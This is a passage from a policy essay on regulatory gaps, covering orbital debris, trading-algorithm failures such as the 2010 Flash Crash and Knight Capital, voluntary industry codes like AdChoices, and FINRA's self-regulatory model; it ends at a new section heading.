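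Debris combines these types. Ordinary litter from launches and dead satellites adds up like emissions, and a few countries produce most of it. Destructive missile tests are closer to smallpox, since one government can undo years of care by the rest. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on states not to conduct such tests, but Russia and China voted against. Removing a large dead object resembles the asteroid case, because a single country could pay for it and all would benefit. Diekmann's game applies only to this last type, because it assumes that one volunteer is enough.

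The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can overcome such obstacles. The United States, the richest country, had good reason to act alone. Barrett reports a 1988 US government estimate that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, even if no other country joined. The treaty also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones' costs. Every UN member eventually joined. National authorities enforce the protocol, which has no international inspectorate.

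No comparable estimate exists for debris that would lead one country to act for everyone. A satellite owner cannot switch to a harmless substitute the way refrigerator makers could replace their chemicals. But a country can use access to its customers as pressure, as the Montreal Protocol used trade. A foreign company that wants to serve the United States by satellite needs the FCC's permission and must meet its debris rules.

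The European Union may apply the same pressure. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would set common rules on collision risk and debris, including for foreign companies that sell satellite services in Europe. On November 19, 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee backed the plan, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee also wants a common method for calculating a mission's environmental footprint. The Act is not yet law, since Parliament and the member governments must still agree on a text. Much of its appeal is that it would replace differing national rules with a single market, and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group announced the vote under the heading *EPP boosts competitiveness in space*. Under the Commission's proposal, national authorities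 would supervise European companies, so the Act would harmonise the rules without creating a single dedicated regulator.

### Whether licences already do a regulator's work

A sceptic could say that a new agency would add little, because operators need a licence before they can act and licences already contain the important rules. If the FCC covered enough of the risk, the case would be better described as absorption by one strong agency than as split jurisdiction. The FCC licenses SpaceX's satellites, which gives it power over most of the world's working satellites. It can stop a launch by withholding approval of the debris plan, and it receives regular reports on how often Starlink satellites have to manoeuvre to avoid collisions. Its Space Bureau, which opened in 2023, has staff who understand the technology. A new agency would need years to build the same authority and expertise.

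This is largely right for new commercial satellites, and it is the main reason to doubt that a separate debris agency would greatly improve their operators' behaviour. The argument is weaker on who is obliged to act. The FCC controls debris through conditions on radio licences, but no law requires it to keep orbits safe. A court could decide that the FCC never had the power to set these conditions, and a later chairman could drop them, as the FAA dropped its proposal on upper stages. Government agencies apply separate standards to their own satellites.

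Licences also apply to one operator at a time. If a company has 10,000 satellites and disposes of 95% of them correctly, 500 dead ones remain in orbit. Even the 99% rate that engineers increasingly recommend would leave 100. Several such companies could each comply with their licences while the total rose beyond what the orbit can safely hold. Turnock therefore wants regulators to first define a sustainable orbit and then adjust every operator's rules to maintain it. The FCC could not do this under its present authority, and no country could do it alone.

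The most dangerous objects have no licence. In 2021 Darren McKnight and colleagues ranked the 50 abandoned objects in low orbit that contributed most to the risk of large collisions. The top twenty were all rocket stages of one Soviet design, each weighing about nine tonnes. Under the Outer Space Treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has registered, so anyone else needs Russia's consent to remove these stages. Removal technology is advancing. In 2024 a spacecraft built by the Japanese company Astroscale flew to within about 15 metres of an old Japanese rocket stage to inspect it, and the company is preparing a mission to bring it down. Japan could arrange this because it owned the rocket and was willing to pay.

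## Trading algorithm failures and existing regulators

Two agencies share authority over automated trading in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, contracts that fix today the price of a later sale. Authority over activity in orbit is also split, but the SEC and CFTC both have a clear duty to keep their markets orderly and can make rules without going back to Congress. They have used that power after large failures, which largely explains why there has been so little demand for a new regulator.

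Existing regulators absorb the risks of trading algorithms one failure at a time. When a trading program fails, the incumbent regulator adopts a rule against the cause. Legislators who might have acted can point to the rule, and reporters lose interest. Anyone who still wants a new agency has to show what the old one could not fix with one more rule, which is hard to do until something else goes wrong. The absence of focusing events cannot explain why trading algorithms lack a dedicated regulator, because they have had several days of visible disaster, unlike antimicrobial resistance, which has had none.

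### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Share prices had already fallen by more than 4% that afternoon, as investors worried about Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

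A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume will sell faster when volume rises, even if no new buyers have arrived. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If traders start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume triples, it sells 2,700. SEC and CFTC staff concluded in a joint report in October 2010 that something like this had happened during the flash crash that May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

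*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the official timeline. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and began to rise.

Many individual shares were still falling. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at quoted prices, had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrawn. Orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy for as little as a penny that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote something. In twenty minutes investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m., including a few at $100,000 a share. The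 Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point, but by 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Critics said the official account of the flash crash put too much weight on one sale. Waddell & Reed, the fund company that press reports named as the seller, said its trades were about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the report had impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. The data company Nanex argued that the seller had only waited for buyers to come to it, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that half of its orders were to sell immediately.

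Kirilenko and his co-authors, working at the CFTC, had records that identified every account. In an early version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices swing more. In the published version, they added that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. Other buyers had to take the rest, and at first they would do so only at much lower prices.

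In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. His orders at times made up 40% of one side of the same futures market, according to Markets Media. He pleaded guilty the next year. The joint report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed. On the day the report was released, CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010), and later evidence supports him. The dispute did little to weaken the response, because a pause in trading helps whatever started the fall.

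### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in shares listed on US exchanges. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new software for the system that sent its orders to market. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to the function when an order was complete, and it did not retest the function afterwards. The new software reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

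In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital copied new code to seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth started an old function called Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails that morning with the words "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Managers watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started Power Peg too.

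In 45 minutes, a trading error at Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Undoing these trades cost more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other financial firms rescued it with $400 million, and it merged with a rival in 2013.

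In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the market access rule, which had been in force for a year when Knight's software failed.

### Who paid, and how quickly

Knight was trading with its own money. The traders on the other side gained what it lost, and its customers got their 212 orders filled. The SEC found that prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so some outsiders ended up worse off and others better off.

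After the Flash Crash, exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, cancelled trades priced more than 60% away from earlier levels. An investor whose automatic order had sold shares at half their earlier price got no relief. Such investors had a real grievance, but they were few. Over 98% of the shares traded in the twenty minutes after 2:40 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

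Markets had also recovered before politicians could act. PoliticsPA's *Kanjorski Comments on CFTC-SEC Staff Report on Stock Market Volatility* credits a House subcommittee chairman with the first congressional hearing on the crash. The SEC and CFTC released a preliminary report twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). Exchanges began a trial of trading halts in June, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. When the full report came out, the SEC's chairman said it "reaffirms the importance" of steps already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

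The Flash Crash is a good test of whether existing regulators absorb new risks, because it happened when Congress was willing to create new regulators. On the day of the crash, the Senate was debating the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest reform of American financial law since the 1930s. The Act abolished one agency and created others, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but Congress left trading algorithms with the SEC and CFTC.

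### The rules that followed

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Market access rule (SEC, 2010) | Brokers must have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. |
| Price bands for single shares (US, from 2013) | Exchanges must prevent trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. |
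| Market-wide halts (US, revised 2013) | Share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, unless the day is nearly over. At 20% it stops until the next day. |
| Systems rule, or Regulation SCI (SEC, 2014) | Exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues must test their systems, keep backups and report failures to the SEC. |
| Article 17 of MiFID II (EU, applied from 2018) | Firms must tell regulators that they use trading algorithms, test them, limit the orders they can send and plan for breakdowns. Regulators may ask how an algorithm works. Firms whose programs act as market makers must keep quoting prices for an agreed part of the day. |

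The SEC also banned stub quotes in 2010. In 2012 it ordered exchanges to build a single record of all orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, because its staff had needed months to reconstruct half an hour of trading. Most of these measures were responses to a particular incident, but the SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, four months before the Flash Crash, much as Curtis was already planning American airspace before the Grand Canyon collision.

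The trading halts work, but they have side effects. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% at its lowest point on May 6, 2010, which would now stop all share trading, and the panic of March 2020 triggered these market-wide halts four times. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times, which left traders unable to work out what many funds were worth. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands contributed to Berkshire Hathaway's main shares being displayed at a price more than 99% too low.

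### The rule that the CFTC gave up

The CFTC was slower than the SEC and at first more ambitious. In 2013 it asked the industry over 120 questions about automated trading (Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*). Its proposal of December 2015 would have made many firms that use algorithms register with it, limit the size and number of orders, test their programs, and keep their source code in a repository for officials (Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC proposes rules on automated trading* (2015)). Officials could have demanded the code without a subpoena. The firms, whose code is often their most valuable possession, objected strongly.

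The agency received 54 letters about the proposal and held a public meeting, then received 19 more letters, all raising concerns. A revised version in November 2016 reduced the layers of controls from three to two, but commenters still called it too detailed and too expensive. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it.

The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, defended the withdrawal in the agency's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). He argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would have stayed fixed while futures volume grew by more than half, and that exchanges know the dangers better than officials do and have the same interest in avoiding them. The CFTC instead adopted three principles, which require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to every electronic order, and to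 notify the agency of significant disruptions. The CFTC judges whether an exchange has acted reasonably, and can ultimately revoke its licence. The futures industry's trade body noted with approval that the principles rested on "extensive discussions" with its members and others (FIA, 2020, *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*).

Tarbert's argument that rules would become outdated is weaker than it looks, because the 2015 proposal named the kinds of control that firms needed and let them choose the settings. His argument about exchanges is better, although exchanges earn fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain. The larger loss was the proposal's registration requirement. Many trading firms hold no customers' money and so need not register with the CFTC, which therefore supervises them mostly through the exchanges.

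### Citigroup's basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. He entered the figure in the box for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an algorithm that was supposed to sell gradually over the day. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before he cancelled the order. The main Swedish index fell about 8% at one point and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

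Two British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in May 2024, partly for breaking rules on algorithmic trading that Britain had taken from EU law. A German regulator fined the bank's German arm about €13 million. Citigroup had lost about $48 million on the trades, so its fines, unlike Knight's, exceeded its losses from the accident. At the time of the trades, the rules had required working controls for four years, and the bank's controls blocked more than half of an absurdly large order.

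### Retreat in 2025 and the arrival of learning programs

In 2023 the SEC proposed extending its systems rule to the largest brokers and requiring brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in software, including AI, that steers investors' choices. In June 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew both proposals and a dozen others. It had already stopped requiring names and addresses in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The CFTC, which Congress designed for five commissioners, ended 2025 with one. The rules in the table survived, and at the end of 2026 trading algorithms remain the responsibility of the agencies that dealt with the Flash Crash.

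Some newer trading programs work out their own strategies. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) put programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to hold back from competing and so made higher profits. Limits on order size would not catch this, and collusion law generally requires an agreement. Nobody knows how often it happens in real markets. Separately, the Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once in a crisis.

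In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding firms that existing rules apply to AI. A regulator can therefore begin to take on a new technology's risks before any failure has occurred.

### Whether failures have become rarer

Outsiders cannot count every failure because firms report many of them only to regulators, so researchers count sudden price movements instead. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted movements of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in under 1.5 seconds, in 100 heavily traded US stocks. There were 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 movements, 444 were in American Airlines shares on January 28, when small investors were driving up the share prices of several companies. Without those, the 2021 total is still 1,017, nearly twice the 2014 total.

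This suggests that the rules did not solve the problem, though the evidence comes from two years and not quite the same stocks. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) also cites research that found small crashes becoming more frequent. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, mention an older collection of 18,520, but it covers far more stocks and cannot be compared directly. A small jump in price is not necessarily caused by a program's failure. Henrichs and his co-authors think that most begin when traders, whether people or computers, cancel orders and leave gaps in the market.

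Large events have continued. US government bond prices shot up and fell back within minutes on October 15, 2014, and Kirilenko and his co-authors cite this in an LSE blog post as a sign that the Flash Crash was not isolated. But no publicly known software failure at an American broker since 2012 seems to have cost as much as Knight's, even though trading volumes have grown a great deal. This suggests that brief disturbances are at least as common as they were, while ruinous ones have become rarer or have not yet recurred.

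### Would a dedicated regulator do better?

The case for relying on existing regulators is stronger here than for data brokers or debris. They investigated quickly, they had legal power over the firms, and CFTC economists could see every account in the market where the Flash Crash began. A new agency would need the same records and much the same staff. Its scope would also be hard to limit. Algorithms accounted for 92% of US share volume in 2019, according to a figure quoted by Henrichs et al., so a regulator of trading algorithms would regulate nearly all share trading, in competition with the SEC.

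The case against relying on existing regulators starts with the tasks they neglect. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will do too little about any goal that is hard to measure and interferes with the others. Suppose that Congress judges an agency on four tasks and can measure three of them well. Effort on the fourth may go unnoticed, and if it also makes the other three harder, officials have good reason to put it off, even if they are neither lazy nor controlled by industry. Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which critics accused of favouring timber production over conservation.

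In markets, the argument is that Congress can count enforcement cases, fines and the cost of trading, but nobody can count the crashes that a control prevented. Controls also cost money and can slow trading. The SEC's record partly fits this argument. Sokol, in a law review note, found that the SEC's cases against high-frequency firms had only peripherally concerned high-frequency trading. The SEC brought no case under the market access rule until Knight had nearly destroyed itself, although Knight's description of its own controls had been incomplete for a year. In its order, the SEC complained that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly", fixing the exact problem each time. One could make a similar complaint about the SEC's own rules on stub quotes, trading halts and systems. But the SEC was hardly ignoring the subject if it wrote those rules, and the argument fits the CFTC's retreat better.

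Biber's remedies for a neglected goal include giving it its own agency, but according to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, separating duties can also lead to neglect and poor coordination. Lee (2019) similarly thinks that expecting each agency to stick to a core mission encourages selective attention. Even a dedicated regulator can have conflicting goals, and Biber lists the FAA as an example because it had to encourage aviation as well as make it safe.

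Biber's milder remedy is to have a second agency watch the first, either commenting on its decisions or able to block them. Congress created something like the commenting version in 2010 with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators that can recommend rules to the SEC and CFTC. The heads of both agencies are members, so the council is not very independent of them. Congress went further for aviation in 1958, leaving accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board when a new agency took over the airspace. The SEC and CFTC, by contrast, investigated the Flash Crash themselves, in markets they already supervised.

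## Voluntary standards and the demand for regulation

An industry that acts early can remove much of the reason for a new law. Stock exchanges began testing trading halts in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash and well before officials had finished explaining it. The exchanges needed the SEC's approval for their halts, but many industries write codes that no public body approves or enforces. Such a code is a voluntary substitute when it takes the place of law, as the "look-up" companies' 1997 privacy code did until the companies shut down the group behind it.

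### Doing just enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry sees a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it $100 million, for an expected cost of $40 million. A voluntary code would cost $15 million and cut the chance of the rule to 10%, bringing the total expected cost to $25 million ($15 million for the code plus $10 million for the remaining risk of the rule). Adopting the code, which no law requires, therefore lowers the industry's expected cost by $15 million.

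Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a voluntary code might lower the chance of regulation. They treat the public as a possible entrant into politics, much as economists treat a new firm as a possible entrant into a market. Just as an established company usually keeps rivals out by making entry less profitable, the industry makes the public better off voluntarily, until a law would add too little to justify the money and effort of campaigning for one.

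To continue the invented example, suppose the rule is worth $150 million to the public, and a $36 million campaign would raise its chance of adoption from 10% to 40%. That increase is worth $45 million, so the campaign is worth running. Now suppose the industry's code already gives the public $30 million of the benefit. The rule would add only $120 million, so the same increase in its chance would be worth $36 million, exactly what the campaign costs. Campaigners no longer have a reason to start, although the code provides only a fifth of the rule's benefit.

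The public still gains in this example. Without the code, it could expect $60 million from the rule, less the $36 million spent on campaigning, or $24 million. With the code, it has $30 million for certain and a 10% chance of another $120 million, for an expected total of $42 million. Pre-emption can therefore benefit both sides, even when the rule would have been better for the public than the code.

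The result depends on a campaign for regulation being worth its cost. If the campaign had cost $50 million, it would not have been worth running, and the industry would not have needed a code. Most people in data brokers' files are close to that position, since campaigning would cost them about as much as they could gain, or more.

Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for their theory in records of toxic chemical releases. Companies cut their releases more where membership in conservation groups, a stand-in for the threat of regulation, had grown. But places with many conservationists may differ in other ways that affect pollution, such as how strictly local officials apply existing law. A later theoretical paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, showed that self-regulation saves administrative expense but also leads to delays, which matter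 for a regulatory gap.

### Whether codes change people's minds

The theory assumes that people want a law less once an industry has acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on American voters, environmental activists reached through the bird conservation society Audubon, and government officials. The experiments concerned environmental proposals, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, and modest voluntary programmes that companies might adopt instead. A voluntary programme reduced demand for stricter government rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which few real programmes achieve. In an account of the research for his business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra extended the idea to finance, suggesting that circuit breakers, which automatically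 halt trading on stock exchanges, might forestall a tax.

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 Americans and repeated part of the original experiment. They chose insecticides that harm bees, the subject on which Malhotra's team had found the largest drop in support for regulation. In the full sample, an industry-wide voluntary effort had no detectable effect on support. Among participants who passed a check on the scenario, support fell by less than two points out of 100.

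When Kim and her co-authors showed participants real publicity about Walmart's insecticide policy, support for regulation rose by about three points. Those who read it were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with lower support for a law. They were also less likely to expect Walmart to fight a law, which was associated with higher support, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste made people think better of the company but did not change their views on a bottle deposit law.

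Results from elsewhere are also mixed. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that a company's change of practice could increase support for legislation, depending on a person's politics. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland, where about 60% favoured state rules for Swiss firms' conduct overseas. Voluntary initiatives lowered that support, but only credible ones lowered it substantially. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment before a Swiss climate referendum, in which offering people a climate-friendly investment did not make them less willing to support the law. The same experiment in Britain gave similar results.

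On this evidence, a voluntary code does little to change ordinary voters' opinions. That weakens the theory less than it might seem to, because laws on obscure subjects usually begin with activists deciding where to spend their money and officials deciding what to work on. Malhotra's team surveyed both groups, but the later studies were of the general public. Kim and her co-authors note that their experiments could not show whether a code makes a company more persuasive when it lobbies regulators directly, or whether it leads activists to campaign against firms instead of for laws.

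### Why a voluntary deal needs a threat

Sometimes an industry negotiates its promises with the government, as AI firms did in their 2026 accord with the White House. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled such deals between a regulator and polluters. An industry facing a 40% chance of a $100 million rule should accept any deal that costs it less than $40 million. If the chance falls to 10%, it should refuse to pay more than $10 million. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, some deal always suits both sides, but the amount of pollution it prevents depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is likely enough, the deal may achieve as much as an ideal law.

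When several firms are involved, each would like the others to make the cuts, so a deal is less likely. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) adds that the outcome also depends on which side has more bargaining power.

Together, the two theories imply that a voluntary code can weaken firms' reason to keep following it. Firms adopt the code because they fear a law, and the code makes a law less likely. The online advertising industry in the United States has gone through this cycle more than once.

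### The advertising industry's opt-out

Advertising networks record which websites people visit to choose which ads to show them. In 1999, while the FTC was looking into the practice, a group of networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and proposed principles that included a way to opt out. According to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, a study of the industry's later programme, the FTC called these principles "a solid self-regulatory scheme" in July 2000 but still recommended a basic privacy law, which Congress never passed.

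By 2003 the FTC's interest in privacy rules "had evaporated", according to the campaign group World Privacy Forum (2011). The group's earlier report, *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007), found that the NAI had only two members in 2002 and 2003. The fading threat of regulation may explain this, but so may the collapse of internet companies after 2000, which closed several of the founding networks. The report also found that the NAI's opt-out did not work consistently.

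The FTC took up the subject again towards the end of the decade, and the industry responded with a larger programme. In 2010 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a new coalition of advertising trade groups, launched AdChoices. A small blue triangle on an ad links to information about the ad and to a website. There, people can ask more than 100 companies to stop using their browsing history to choose ads, though the companies may still collect it.

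At a White House event in February 2012, the alliance promised to go further and honour a "do not track" setting in web browsers, so that people would not have to use its website. It walked out of the talks on a technical standard in September 2013. By then a federal law was unlikely, and Congress has not passed one since.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, found that only 0.23% of American ad views on one advertising exchange came from users who had opted out through AdChoices. Ads shown to those users brought in 52% less than comparable ads. At these rates the programme cost sellers of advertising space about 0.12% of their revenue, whereas a law that ended tracking for everyone might have cost them around half. These figures are rough, because advertisers would adjust if tracking ended, but the programme clearly cost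 sellers little.

The low figure may not mean that few people object to tracking, because people behave differently when the choice is put to them directly. In April 2021 Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most American users refused. PPC Land's *85% of Americans now recognize the AdChoices icon, DAA survey finds* (2026) reports on the alliance's own survey of 1,003 Americans in February 2026. It found that 85% recognised the icon, 67% said they had clicked it at some time, and 88% expected advertisers to use their interests at least sometimes, but 42% chose a wrong explanation of what the icon does.

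The design of AdChoices also made opting out hard. It records a person's refusal in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so people who delete their cookies unknowingly cancel the refusal. Browsers that block tracking cookies also block the opt-out. When a reporter tried the tool for The Markup's *I Tried to Use the Ad Tech Industry’s Tool to Opt Out* (2021), 38 of the 129 participating companies processed his first request in Firefox, and 108 did in Chrome. He could not opt out of all 129 even after about half a dozen more attempts, and one company asked him to upload his driving licence.

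Companies have also broken their promises. In July 2011, Consumer Watchdog (2011) asked the FTC to investigate eight NAI members that a Stanford University study had found tracking people after promising to stop. Two industry bodies do check that companies comply with the programme, and can refer offenders to government agencies. The alliance's director told The Markup that they had brought more than 120 cases. A company that breaks a public promise may also face an FTC case for deception, but this does not apply to companies that never joined, because they made no such promise.

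It is harder to say whether AdChoices prevented a federal law. The FTC wanted one in 2000 despite the industry's principles, and Congress has also failed to pass broader privacy bills that had nothing to do with advertising. The programme more likely gave legislators a respectable reason not to act. In California, by contrast, privacy rules require businesses to treat a browser's opt-out signal as a valid refusal, much as the alliance had promised to do. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to honour such signals.

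### Self-regulation with the law behind it

Voluntary standards sometimes become binding, as the 25-year debris guideline did through national licences. American stockbrokers went further and made their whole system of self-regulation part of public regulation. That system began with a code that investment bankers wrote under a New Deal law of 1933. The code lost its legal force when the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935. The young SEC could not watch the thousands of small dealers who traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations under the SEC's supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered as one in 1939.

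William Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, wanted the industry to take the lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Credible threats play the same role in Segerson and Miceli's model. The Act also gave firms a reason to join, a selective incentive in Olson's sense, by letting members give one another discounts that they denied to non-members. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

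FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation funded by fees and fines from its members, roughly 3,200 firms with more than 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, sets the examinations brokers must pass, inspects firms, monitors trading and runs the arbitration panels that hear most customers' complaints. It can fine a firm or expel it, which bars the firm from dealing with the public. Since 2017 it has required the people chiefly responsible for designing a member firm's share-trading algorithms to register and pass an examination. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty, for failings that included outages and the use of poorly supervised software to approve customers for options trading.

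FINRA's authority comes from securities law. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can change them, overturn a punishment or remove FINRA's officers. A disciplined firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is not a dedicated regulator because it is not a public body, but FINRA and the SEC together leave no gap in responsibility for brokers. The arrangement gives the government many inspectors at no cost to taxpayers, which helps explain why some people now propose a similar body for AI.

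### What critics say of FINRA's record

The oldest complaint is that an industry will not police itself strictly. A dealers' association, the predecessor of FINRA, owned and regulated the Nasdaq share market. Dealers there could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that they almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares abruptly began to use odd eighths. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Dozens of firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

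FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, and staff did not fully investigate, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities. FINRA regularly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an investment advice business, which FINRA does not oversee. The SEC, which did oversee investment advisers, also missed Madoff's fraud despite detailed warnings, so these cases do not show that a government agency would have done better.

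*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public register to study about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. It found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely to commit further misconduct as the average adviser was to commit any. About half lost their jobs after an offence, and 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar such people but has generally left hiring decisions to employers. However, the study was possible only because FINRA makes the records public.

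The register has had weaknesses. In 2013, lawyers who represent investors found that arbitrators had granted about nine in ten requests from brokers to erase settled complaints from the register. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

Some brokers make the opposite objection, that FINRA has a government's power without a government's duties. It does not have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests, and neither elected officials nor their appointees choose its board. In 2023 FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body cannot use such power without government supervision. The court left FINRA's other powers in place for the time being, but by its reasoning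 a self-regulatory organisation that can impose serious penalties needs a public agency to review them.

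## Legal and legislative hurdles to a new agency

A public agency like the SEC, which oversees FINRA, can bind private firms only under a law passed by Congress, and Congress may not pass a law even when most people want it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of American adults wanted more government regulation of what companies do with personal data, but Congress has not passed a general federal privacy law, partly because of the high hurdles in Congress and then in rule-making.

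### The route through Congress

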